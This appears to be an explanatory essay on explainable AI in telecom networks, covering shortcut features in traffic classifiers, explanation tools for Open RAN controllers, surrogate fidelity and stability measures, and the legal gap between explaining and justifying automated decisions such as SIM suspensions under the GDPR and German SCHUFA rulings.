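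*Bias in the Shadows*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), looks for shortcuts without explaining any model. It ranks every packet field by how strongly it is associated with the labels, and an expert examines the top-ranked fields. Across 19 datasets, including ISCX VPN, the suspicious fields were of three types: addresses, ports and server names that nearly give away the label; counters and timestamps that identify a session; and fields such as time-to-live that depend on the surrounding network. Whether a field is a shortcut can depend on the task. For example, the server name is a reasonable clue to which app somebody is using, but malware can easily change it.

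### What a shortcut means for a subscriber

Suppose an operator uses the first of the netUnicorn detectors to quarantine home connections, and one subscriber has installed a second router behind the operator's own. The extra router lowers the time-to-live by one, so the detector mistakes the subscriber's traffic for an attack. A SHAP explanation would correctly rank time-to-live as the most important feature, but the subscriber could not dispute its value, because the value is accurate. The subscriber would instead have to argue that the value has nothing to do with attacks, which is hard without knowing what the training data looked like.

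The subscriber may not be able to get that information either, given the German ruling that the GDPR gives no right to information about a model's scientific soundness. The operator's engineers or a supervisory authority are therefore more likely to find the fault. They also have more reason to look for it, because correcting the model helps everyone with a second router, while a successful complaint may restore only one connection.

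### Controllers and chains of decisions

A tree shows what a controller does in each state, but an operator may also want to know what its actions lead to. EXPLORA, an explanation tool for Open RAN, represents a controller's behaviour as a graph. Mhatre, Adelantado and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing AI Transparency* that the graph links the controller's actions to the network states it received as input. Each node is an action, and its attributes contain network measurements such as throughput, the amount of data delivered per second. For a controller that divides radio capacity between slices, an engineer could look up the throughput that normally goes with a particular division.

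EXPLORA can also change the controller's decisions, for example by replacing an action that is likely to perform poorly with a better one from the graph. Mhatre and colleagues extended this feature to consider throughput and delay together and evaluated it in a simulator. If EXPLORA replaces an action, a complete explanation of what happened to a phone would have to include the replacement.

For controllers that plan for the whole network, Metis uses weights instead of trees. For routing, it gives each pairing of a route with one of its links a weight between 0 and 1, then searches for a small set of high weights that leaves the routing decisions almost unchanged. The links that keep high weights are the ones that mattered to those decisions. One route's first link had a weight of 0.886 because it led to the shortest path, and a link on another route had a weight of 0.878 because it avoided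 congestion.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the controller. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) does this for software that decides which base stations a phone should connect to. The software scores each possible action with a weighted sum of the inputs, much like the formula for the SIM, but a neural network calculates new weights for every situation. Training penalises weights that change abruptly between similar situations, so the formula for one moment also roughly applies to the next.

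In a simulation with three phones and three base stations, this controller earned an average reward of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary neural network and 1.428 for the best conventional rule. The difference between the first two is far smaller than the variation between runs. To describe the controller's general behaviour, Nowosadko and colleagues calculated how strongly each input favoured the chosen action over the closest alternative. They grouped similar decisions before averaging, because opposite influences would otherwise cancel out.

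The simulation was very small, and stronger penalties reduced the reward. The explanation is also incomplete, because it gives the weights but not the reason the neural network chose them. For example, the operator could tell the courier that each call counted for 0.02 today, but not why each had counted for 0.01 the day before. Each explanation also covers a single step, so it cannot reveal a strategy that unfolds over many steps.

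### Tracing an alert through several controllers

*Context Graph* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that connects the decisions of different programs in an Open RAN network. Its nodes include measurements, operator policies, decisions and alerts, and its links show what triggered a decision and what followed from it. The example comes from a simulated network of 12 cells, in which one xApp sets transmission power and another divides capacity between slices.

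| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 240.0 | The operator's policy gives priority to a slice for urgent, low-delay traffic |
| 294.0 | A measurement shows heavy traffic in cell 10 |
| 294.4 | The power xApp increases the transmission power of cell 10 |
| 295.0 | Interference has reduced signal quality in neighbouring cell 2 by 1.2 decibels |
| 295.9 | The capacity xApp moves capacity in cell 2 to the urgent slice |
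| 296.0 | Ordinary broadband in cell 2 has lost 7.1 megabits per second |
| 296.1 | An alert reports that the service has fallen below the agreed level |

An engineer who starts from the alert reaches the power decision in four steps: the drop in throughput, the capacity decision, the weaker signal that triggered it, and the increase in power. A separate query about the capacity decision leads back to the policy. SHAP could explain why the capacity xApp reacted to the weak signal, but would not lead the engineer to cell 10. Somebody whose download slowed in cell 2 was affected by a decision about phones in another cell, even though each xApp may have behaved sensibly.

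Events that happen close together may not be cause and effect, so the system tests each suspected link. It uses a model of the radio network to estimate what would have happened without the decision, and marks the decision as a cause only if that estimate differs enough from what did happen. In 30 simulated runs, 87.3 per cent of the links marked as causes were real, and the system found 86.6 per cent of the real links. Of the links suspected from timing alone, fewer than 10 per cent were real. The share of marked links that were real fell to around 50 per cent when the error in the model's signal strength estimates was 8 decibels instead of the 2 used in the main test.

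In real networks, suppliers have no standard way of recording an xApp's decisions, so the system may have to guess them from changes in the measurements. Small differences between clocks can make an effect appear to come before its cause. The graph also treats each xApp as a single unit, so an engineer who wants to know why the power xApp chose that increase still needs one of the other methods.

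### Using an interpretable model from the start

An operator can avoid much of this by choosing a model that people can read. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for doing so whenever the stakes are high. She reasoned, as do Nowosadko and colleagues, that an interpretable model's explanation comes from the mechanism that makes the decision rather than from a second model that may be wrong about the first.

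Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *inRAN* that network controllers may keep learning from new data, while most explanation methods assume a model that stays the same. An explanation from last week may therefore describe a controller that has since changed. Their system learns formulas that predict how quickly an application will respond, then calculates how much radio capacity to give it. In one formula, the term for capacity is −0.4535 × a, where a is the amount of capacity on a standardised scale. An engineer can see from this term that more capacity means less delay, and roughly how much less.

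On a working test network with one connected device, inRAN had to keep the response time below 500 milliseconds with a probability of at least 70 per cent. It achieved this in 92.67 per cent of control rounds, compared with 55.67 and 77.33 per cent for two rival systems. Each round took about 25 seconds, including 21 for retraining. Zhao and colleagues expect graphics processors to reduce this to a few seconds, which would still be too slow for most xApps. The comparison also left out explanation tools such as EXPLORA, so it does not show how inRAN compares with a neural controller that an operator explains afterwards. Because inRAN uses ten formulas at once and updates them every round, an operator would have many versions to keep.

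Supporters of complex models argue that readable ones perform worse. Meng and colleagues found it difficult to train a tree directly to the level it reached by imitating a neural network. They tentatively suggest that a large neural network contains many possible solutions, so training only has to find a good one, while a small model offers few chances of finding one. An operator may therefore need the neural network for training even without deploying it.

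DeRAN, the system in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), condenses dozens of measurements into a few concepts that engineers already use, such as "target cell load", and then imitates a neural controller with short formulas or rules over those concepts. A rule might hand a phone over if the target cell has a strong signal and a low load. Lu and colleagues consider the rules from tools such as Metis and EXPLORA too large and fragmented for operators to understand. On a working 5G network with 14 phones, DeRAN kept 78 per cent of the neural controller's reward when dividing capacity and 87 per cent when deciding handovers. It did better than Metis on both tasks, with simpler rules. Metis's loss of under 2 per cent on video streaming and data-centre traffic is therefore a poor guide to how well it imitates radio controllers.

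The evidence for classifiers is more favourable to simple models. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared an ordinary decision tree with NetMamba, a large model pre-trained on network traffic, on six datasets. The tree was more accurate on three of them, including ISCX VPN, where it reached 91.3 per cent against NetMamba's 88.5. It was clearly worse only at recognising applications under varying network conditions, by about five percentage points. But its inputs were the first bytes of each packet, and a rule about byte 47 of the third packet explains little. Removing addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on ISCX VPN by about five points, so the tree had relied on shortcuts too. A readable model does not prevent this, but it gives a competent engineer a better chance of noticing.

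For fraud scoring, an operator could train a small tree or a formula alongside a random forest like Hegde and Shah's and compare their errors on new customers. If the simpler model gives staff a few more cases per thousand to review, the operator would struggle to explain to the courier, or to a supervisory authority, why it needed the forest.

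## How closely an explanation matches the model

If an operator keeps a random forest for fraud scoring, the separate method that explains its suspensions may get the forest wrong. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. For a surrogate, the usual measure is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model reach the same decision. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the formula:

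fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's decision in case i, and g(xᵢ) is the surrogate's. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they differ.

Fidelity is different from accuracy, which measures how well decisions match the facts. If the courier is honest, a surrogate that predicts an active SIM is right about the courier but wrong about the model. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore recommends assessing fidelity and accuracy separately. A legal explanation needs fidelity because it must describe the procedure actually applied, including its errors.

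### Twenty suspensions in a thousand

Suppose the model suspends 20 of 1,000 subscribers. A surrogate that never suspends anyone agrees with the model on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98 per cent. It explains none of the suspensions, which are the only decisions anyone is likely to ask about. *DeforestVis* (2023) uses overall agreement to judge its surrogates, but notes that this measure can be inadequate when one outcome is rare or some errors are more serious than others.

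The following table compares this surrogate with two invented trees. The last column gives a score that Burger calls skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's disagreement with the model to that of a simple reference. The reference here never suspends anyone. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no improvement on the reference.

| Surrogate | Same decision as the model | Model's suspensions it reproduces | Its own suspensions that match the model's | Skill |
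|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never suspends | 980 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 | None to check | 0 |
| Cautious tree | 990 of 1,000 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Strict tree | 960 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 60 | −1 |

The cautious tree's overall agreement with the model is only one percentage point higher than the useless surrogate's. The strict tree scores lowest on both overall agreement and skill, but it is the only one that reproduces every suspension. It does so by also suspending 40 subscribers whose SIMs the model left active, so it describes a harsher model than the real one. Because no single figure covers both missed and extra suspensions, an operator should report how many of the model's suspensions the surrogate reproduces and how many of the surrogate's suspensions the model also made.

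Twenty suspensions are also too few for a reliable estimate. A tree that reproduces 15 of them might reproduce anywhere from about half to nearly nine tenths of all suspensions. The operator can easily get a larger sample by running the tree and the model on old records until it has several hundred suspensions. Nobody has to investigate whether the subscribers committed fraud, because fidelity only measures whether the tree's output matches the model's.

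### Close to the threshold

A balanced test set can still overstate how closely a surrogate matches the model. *AtomEx* (2026) reports surrogates for image-recognition models that agreed with the original in 99 per cent of cases on a balanced set. Most of the images that the original rejected were easy cases, unrelated to the class being tested. Among images that it rejected only narrowly, agreement was between 51 and 80 per cent, but the test included very few of them. The telecom equivalent is a subscriber who scores 0.79 or 0.81, and such subscribers have the most reason to contest the decision.

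Burger found a similar weakness in surrogates that imitate a model only near one case, as LIME's do. The experiment examined 50 points where a neural network trained on artificial data was almost undecided. For each point, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point. Only 4.3 per cent of the copies fell that close, so the larger error had little effect on the overall average. Before sending a letter based on LIME, an operator should therefore compare the surrogate's score for the courier's own record with the model's. If the surrogate gives 0.7 where the model gave 0.9, it explains a score that would have left the SIM active.

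### Removing the inputs that mattered

A feature attribution doesn't make decisions that can be compared with the model's, so researchers remove the inputs it ranks highest, usually replacing them with average values, and measure how much the model's output changes. If the attribution is faithful, removing a high-ranked input should change the output more than removing a low-ranked one.

With the original SIM formula, replacing one of the courier's inputs with the average lowers the score by exactly that input's SHAP value. When the formula includes the bonus for making many calls mostly to new numbers, the SHAP values are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2, but replacing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, because replacing either calls or new numbers cancels the whole bonus. The correlation between the two lists is 0.98 instead of 1 even though the SHAP values are exact, so a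 slightly imperfect result can come from the test rather than the explanation.

Removing inputs can also create records that no network would produce, such as a UDP flow with flags that exist only in TCP, a different protocol for carrying data. A model's answers for impossible records reveal little about how it treats real traffic. LIME's altered copies can have the same problem. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ordinary LIME with a version that keeps its copies within protocol rules, using four intrusion detection datasets and three types of classifier.

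The correlation between LIME's attributions and the effect of removing inputs changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, which would mean that its rankings were slightly worse than random. SHAP stayed first, at 0.63 and then 0.62, while integrated gradients dropped from second to third. But El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the removal test itself broke the protocol rules, so its results for both versions are uncertain.

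Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations without removing features. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature value and measure how closely the total matches the model's output on new cases. For example, a telephone fundraiser who makes 40 calls a day, all to new numbers, should score 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.2, the same as the original SIM formula gives.

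The researchers also tested the measures themselves by damaging explanations by known amounts and checking which measures detected the damage. A common measure called infidelity failed this test when they shuffled an explanation's contents. Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP did best when features depended on each other, as call volume and new numbers probably do. When features were independent, it did slightly worse than a simpler method that plots the model's average output for each value of one feature.

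### Stability

*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations and that repeating the calculation gives the same result. It does not guarantee fidelity. If an operator told every suspended subscriber "you made too many calls", its explanations would be stable but would often misstate the reason for the suspension.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured repeatability by dividing the number of inputs that two lists of top features share by the number that appear in either list. Ordinary LIME scored a perfect 1 in six of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. In the same six, the version that followed protocol rules scored between 0.39 and 0.86, with an average of 0.575, so the perfect scores had depended on how LIME generated its copies. The results also varied with the classifier and the data, which fits the argument in *Position* (2026) that stability is a property of a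 model and a method together. An operator that replaces its random forest with XGBoost therefore has to test stability again.

An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful to the model. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in US census data by fitting LIME's formulas to similar people. Drawing a second sample of similar people changed the most important feature in 8 per cent of cases. Shuffling the values within the sample changed it in up to 20.4 per cent, but the formulas' errors on similar real people hardly changed. Two letters could therefore give the courier different main reasons and be equally faithful to the model. LIME's standard sampling named a different top feature in 90 per cent of cases, and its error was more than twice as large.

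Across 268 correctly detected attacks, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found that logic-based explanations of 5G alerts were more consistent than SHAP's. Within one type of attack, a flood of connection requests, the SHAP value of average packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. However, they judged SHAP by how much its values varied and the logic-based method by how often an input appeared in its explanations, and the second standard is easier to meet.

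### How often methods disagree

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared 66 pairs of explanation set-ups on each dataset. The two set-ups in a pair differed in the method, the model or both. The average overlap between their five top-ranked inputs was between 0.168 and 0.322. Two lists of five that share two inputs contain eight distinct inputs, which gives an overlap of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so a typical pair agreed on about two of the five.

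Some of this disagreement came from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two methods that disagree about one model from two models that make the same predictions for different reasons. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one dataset, the rank correlation between the methods was −0.137, so they tended slightly toward opposite rankings of the inputs. But the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, was above 0.91 on three datasets when both explained the same network and used the same rule for choosing a comparison record.

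The high correlations support Sarpong and Commey's advice to check that two methods explain the same output and make the same comparison before treating a disagreement as a fault. Even when two methods agree, both can be wrong if they use the same unsuitable comparison record.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found that, for one kind of port scan, in which an attacker looks for open services, the total number of bytes appeared in 91.6 per cent of the logic-based explanations, while SHAP gave it no importance. They see this as a sign that SHAP misses features that matter for security. The disagreement may also arise because the two methods measure different things. An ordinary value can help to guarantee the alert without raising the score.

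Agreement with security analysts is a poor test of whether an explanation matches the model, though security staff might prefer the method that agrees with them. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to contradict the analysts, so an operator that chooses a method for its agreement with them could end up with one that hides the problem. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, compared methods on real alerts from a university security centre in Estonia, where analysts named the five features they consider most important. DeepLIFT agreed best with the analysts and also did best on faithfulness, stability under small changes and simplicity.

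### What a regulator can check

An operator can make an explanation misrepresent its model. A supervisory authority that sees only the courier's letter cannot detect this, because three contributions that add up to 0.9 would look just as convincing if the software had really used the courier's address.

The authority therefore needs to run the exact model version that made the decision, on records it chooses. Counterfactuals are the easiest statements to verify. The authority can check the operator's claim that 14 calls a day would have kept the SIM active with one run, and *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that "what-if" answers taken directly from the model have perfect fidelity. Attributions are harder to verify, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues warn that outside audits may require many queries. An authority with limited time should start with the suspended subscribers, since a random sample of a thousand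 subscribers would include only about 20 of them.

### Fidelity and length

Making a surrogate longer can nearly always make it more faithful. *LIMEtree* shows that a tree reaches perfect fidelity if it has a separate end point for every combination of inputs. With 12 yes-or-no inputs, that means 4,096 end points. *LIMEtree* describes this as extreme overfitting, because the tree just lists the model's answers.

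The courier would need to read only the path to one end point, not the whole tree. In a balanced tree of that size, the path has 12 tests. But the tests might amount to "between 19 and 21 calls a day, and between 74 and 76 per cent of them to new numbers". This is accurate, but it repeats the courier's own record without showing which fact raised the score. The three-test tree is readable but wrong about the fundraiser.

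Logic-based explanations are an exception, because they can be short and still guarantee the decision. On one of the 5G datasets, they included 6 to 15 of the 92 inputs, compared with 20 to 25 for SHAP. However, they don't include the weights that the German SCHUFA judgments require.

Fidelity scores do not measure whether a subscriber understands an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer make this point about their own test, which measures how much information an explanation carries. Testing understanding requires people, who could, for instance, try to predict the model's decisions from the explanation. An operator could give former customers a draft letter and ask them whether a SIM with 14 calls a day would have stayed active.

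When an attribution is long, the operator can shorten the list and state what it left out. Suppose a random forest uses 17 inputs and scores the courier 0.7 above the average subscriber. In its letter, the operator could list the four largest contributions, which total 0.6, and state that the other 13 add 0.1 in total. Large positive and negative contributions can cancel out within that remainder, so the operator should also name any input that would have kept the SIM active if its value had been average.

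## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

A midwife could easily have the same record as the courier. She phones new patients all day, and she might change handsets twice in a month because she dropped her phone, borrowed an old one and then replaced it. Her SIM scores 0.9 and the operator suspends it. Her calls contributed 0.3 to the score compared with the average subscriber's. That explanation describes the formula accurately, but the suspension is still a mistake.

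An explanation covers how the midwife's inputs led to her score, while a justification covers why the decision was lawful, correct and proportionate. Someone using a SIM for fraud could have the same record as the midwife and would receive the same letter, so the operator needs further facts to defend its decision.

| What a justification adds | What the operator has to show the midwife | Why "calls contributed 0.3" is not enough |
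|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | She really made 20 calls a day | A miscounted call adds as much as a real one |
| A lawful basis | The law allows it to analyse her call records for this purpose and to let software decide alone | The figure would be the same if the analysis were illegal |
| A valid link to fraud | People with her record usually turn out to be fraudsters | The formula's weight is not a fraud rate |
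| Proportionality | Nothing milder would have worked as well | The score does not depend on what happens to the SIM afterwards |
| A chance to contest | An employee who can lift the suspension will hear her side | The figure gives her nobody to call |

Suppose the operator investigates 200 earlier suspensions and confirms fraud in 150 of them. The other 50 people were wrongly suspended. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much of their service the operator blocked. SIM boxes make many outgoing calls and receive few, so blocking only outgoing calls would stop most of this fraud, and a wrongly suspended midwife could still receive a call from a patient in labour. An operator that cuts off the whole line needs a reason for not using the narrower block.

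### Why an explanation cannot show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a formal argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that distinguishes misjudging the person from misjudging the evidence. The operator misjudged the midwife because she is not a fraudster. It also misjudged the evidence if fraud among people with her record is rarer than the threshold it chose for suspension. The researchers' argument is mainly about misjudging the evidence.

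1. The suspension misjudges the evidence if the true chance of fraud, given her record, is below the operator's chosen level.
2. Explanation methods such as LIME only query the model. They show how its output changes with the inputs, but they have no access to the true chance of fraud.
3. To find a mistake, she therefore has to compare the explanation with something she knows, such as a rule of thumb that long-standing customers are less likely to be fraudsters.
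4. If the explanation conflicts with a rule that really holds, the model must be wrong about some records close to hers.
5. The model can be wrong about a nearby record and right about hers.
6. The conflict is therefore not enough to overturn her suspension.

The fourth step is the most favorable to explanations because it assumes that her rule is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues proved versions of the rule for counterfactuals, LIME and anchors (sets of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision). For counterfactuals and anchors, a conflict implies a wrong decision somewhere nearby. For LIME, it implies only an inaccurate estimate, if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough.

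They support the fifth step with counterexamples. In one, each person has a single input x between 0 and 1, the true chance of the outcome is also x, and the right decision is "yes" above 0.5. For inputs of 0.5 or more, the model estimates the chance as 2 − 2x. A person at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 and a "yes", which is correct. LIME's explanation correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance rises. The explanation has perfect fidelity and exposes a real fault in the model, but the decision should stand.

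In a case from German credit data, a decision tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan safer, so the model is clearly wrong somewhere, but the error could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the rejection at 1,344. The inconsistency is a good reason for an employee to review the case, but it doesn't prove that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

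The theorems do not cover ordinary SHAP values, and a footnote discusses only one variant. But the same point holds for SHAP in the midwife's case. Her SHAP values depend on her record, the model and the comparison group, so they would be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 whether fraud was common or extremely rare among people with her record.

### Faulty and forbidden inputs

An attribution can still help someone win a complaint. If the operator's list gave the midwife's nationality a contribution of 0.2, she could object to its use, and her objection would be equally strong whether or not she had committed fraud. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a rejected borrower who learns that the model discriminates by age and uses this in court.

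This reply limits the German argument more than it refutes it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left out ethical objections such as discrimination and considered only whether a decision fits the evidence. Many legal complaints concern how an organisation reached a decision, and an attribution can supply the main fact in those cases. It can also help an engineer find a shortcut in the training data.

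A list of inputs is less useful for ruling out discrimination. The share of a subscriber's calls that go to one foreign country may stand in for nationality, but the list would show it only as an ordinary call statistic. Listing how much each input contributed can also hide faulty data if the operator leaves out the underlying values. The midwife cannot check "Calls: 0.3", but "20 calls a day" lets her notice that the system counted calls she had only forwarded to a colleague.

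### Evidence that could restore the SIM

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is evidence that the data were incorrect. If the midwife really made 8 calls a day and forwarded the others, her score is 0.16 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.66, and the SIM should be active. The operator can hardly object without questioning the model it relies on.

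Another is what they call *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the operator trains its random forest 100 times, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, and 70 of the forests suspend the midwife while 30 do not. If her record warrants a suspension, 30 of the forests are wrong, and if it does not, 70 are wrong, so a forest picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of misjudging her record. This assumes that the data are accurate and the operator has no good reason to prefer its own version.

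The third is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. The midwife could send proof of her professional registration, and the operator's own records may show that patients ring her constantly, which would be odd for a SIM box. These facts can show she is innocent even if the model treated its three inputs correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. But real models are not ideal, and the operator has no formula for weighing a registration certificate, so an employee has to judge it.

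They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The argument is good for incorrect data and additional facts, because Article 22(3) lets people state their point of view and contest the decision. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity. In the SCHUFA judgments, German courts denied any right to information about a model's scientific soundness, and a count of disagreeing models seems much like such information. An operator could still calculate this count for its own use and send the cases with the most disagreement to an employee before suspending anyone.

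### What legal experts made of three methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanation methods by whether people could use them to exercise their rights. The study's fictional bank used a random forest to predict the risk of each loan and refused applicants whose risk score was too high. The experts filled in an online questionnaire as if they were the bank's internal legal adviser. The researchers received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

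The experts saw explanations from SHAP, DiCE and LORE. DiCE produced several counterfactuals for the same applicant. LORE gave the rule behind the decision and another rule that would have led to the opposite decision. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes using grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on legal compliance, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied were closely connected to how much it helped the customer exercise their rights. The study also discusses the conflict between a bank that wants to protect its model and a customer who wants to challenge the decision.

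The study used nine questionnaires from participants chosen for their work on AI and law, so it cannot establish what lawyers in general think. It came out shortly before the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but its main finding agrees with that ruling, because the Court also derived what an explanation must contain from the person's need to contest the decision. The researchers assumed that the bank explained its model truthfully, so the experts' criticisms apply even to honest explanations.

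### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally meets its transparency duties without giving the customer anything useful. He writes that developers created explanation methods to improve their models, while customers need knowledge they can act on. His subject is consumer credit, but the argument also applies to a suspended SIM.

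Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. A judge may be swayed by mood or intuition, but the parties expect the judgment to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not a description of the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert witness also cannot simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank, likewise, should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

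For the midwife, a justification in this sense would state the facts about her calls, the contract term on fraud, and why those facts made fraud likely enough to suspend her without a warning. Górski finds support in EU data protection guidelines, which recommend telling people which data the organisation used, why those data are pertinent, and why a profile is relevant to the decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) also notes that legal explanations may go beyond causes, but adds that the law can allow them to be written for an average customer instead of adapted to each person.

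The comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge's written reasons are open to appeal, and a judge who could not find adequate reasons would be expected to change the ruling. An operator can write a persuasive letter after its software has decided, even if the reasons in it played no part in the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to constrain them, which would make such letters very easy to produce. The midwife therefore also needs a faithful explanation, so that she can tell whether the operator's reasons have anything to do with the calculation.

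It is also doubtful that the right to an explanation includes everything Górski wants. He acknowledges that other scholars' broad readings have been called "creative", and the German SCHUFA judgments did not go that far. But even if an operator never has to send the midwife a full justification, it still has to have one, because the GDPR makes it responsible for showing that its processing is lawful.

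*Lost in Translation* (2024) calls explainable AI an insufficient and even risky tool for protecting rights and urges regulators to reconsider pursuing it. *An Uninterpretable Right* attributes its shortcomings to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. These criticisms seem too pessimistic for a case like the midwife's, where a short list of facts would reveal the forwarded calls. They are more convincing for a random forest with hundreds of inputs, none of which she could recognise as a mistake.

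A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research trying to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Part of the difficulty may be that the law makes several different demands. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements from data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf.

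The person affected by a decision may be unable to read or understand even a good justification of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that somebody in India may be reading it in a second language on a basic phone. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites the related objection that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge that most people lack.

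### Justifying slower traffic

Network law already requires providers to justify some decisions without giving anyone a right to an explanation. Article 3(3) of Regulation (EU) 2015/2120, the EU's net neutrality law, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally but allows reasonable traffic management. A reasonable measure must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It must be based on objective differences in the technical quality that categories of traffic need, not on commercial considerations. It must not monitor the specific content of the traffic or last longer than necessary.

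Blocking or slowing particular services or categories must meet a stricter test. A provider may do so only when necessary to comply with the law, protect the security of the network, or deal with imminent, exceptional or temporary congestion. During congestion, it must treat equivalent categories equally.

Suppose an operator slows video in a crowded cell but exempts its own video service. An attribution for one slowed flow might correctly show that packet sizes and timing led the classifier to label it as video. The explanation would be the same if the operator had slowed every video service. To find the discrimination, a regulator has to compare how the operator treated different services. It also has to know how full the cell was and when the restriction ended to judge whether the restriction was proportionate.

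The European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 that would bring the net neutrality rules into a wider telecom law. The Commission said the act would preserve the open internet principles and clarify how they apply to innovative services. If the final law does this, operators would still need the same kind of justification for slowing video, but they might find it easier to defend specialised services such as priority slices.

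### Contract data sent to SCHUFA

On 14 October 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), accepted a justification for a mobile operator's practice of reporting all its postpaid customers to SCHUFA. The judgment in case VI ZR 431/24, BGH's *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025), concerned reports that a customer had started or ended a contract, sent with the details needed to identify that customer. Such information is called positive data because it does not involve missed payments or other misconduct. A consumer association wanted the court to ban the practice.

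The operator relied on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's own interests or rights override it. Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest that the GDPR's preamble mentions by name. The operator said that fraudsters obtained expensive phones by using false identities or signing many contracts in quick succession, for instance six in a week. It estimated that the data was worth a seven-figure sum each year for preventing fraud.

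On necessity, the court considered several milder alternatives:

- **Asking for consent** would not work as well, because fraudsters would refuse or withdraw it.
- **Reporting only missed payments** would come too late, since somebody who signs six contracts in a week has not missed any yet.
- **Reporting only suspicious customers** would defeat the purpose, because the operator needs the data to find out who is suspicious.
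- **Selling phones separately from contracts** would mean changing a lawful business model, which the court would not require. Fraud also occurs without a phone being included.

The court then weighed the customers' interests against the benefits of reporting. It accepted that the operator reported everyone without individual suspicion, and that this affected the rights to privacy and data protection. But fraud could cause heavy losses and raise prices for honest customers, and reporting might also protect them against identity theft. The court did not consider the data sensitive, because signing a phone contract is an ordinary event that reveals little about a person's preferences or private life. Customers could also reasonably expect the reporting, since the operator gives them credit and mentions SCHUFA in its privacy notice.

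Germany's data protection authorities had taken the opposite view in 2021. The court replied that their resolutions were not binding and did not expressly consider fraud prevention. It also objected that the authorities had required the company's interests to outweigh the customer's. Under the GDPR, the processing is unlawful only if the customer's interests outweigh the company's, so the company prevails if the interests are equally strong.

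The ruling is narrow. The association had not disputed the operator's account of the fraud, and the ban it requested would also have covered lawful transfers. The court did not examine how SCHUFA used the data in credit scores or whether such scoring complied with Article 22. An operator that wanted to refuse a customer because of six recent contracts would have to justify that decision separately.

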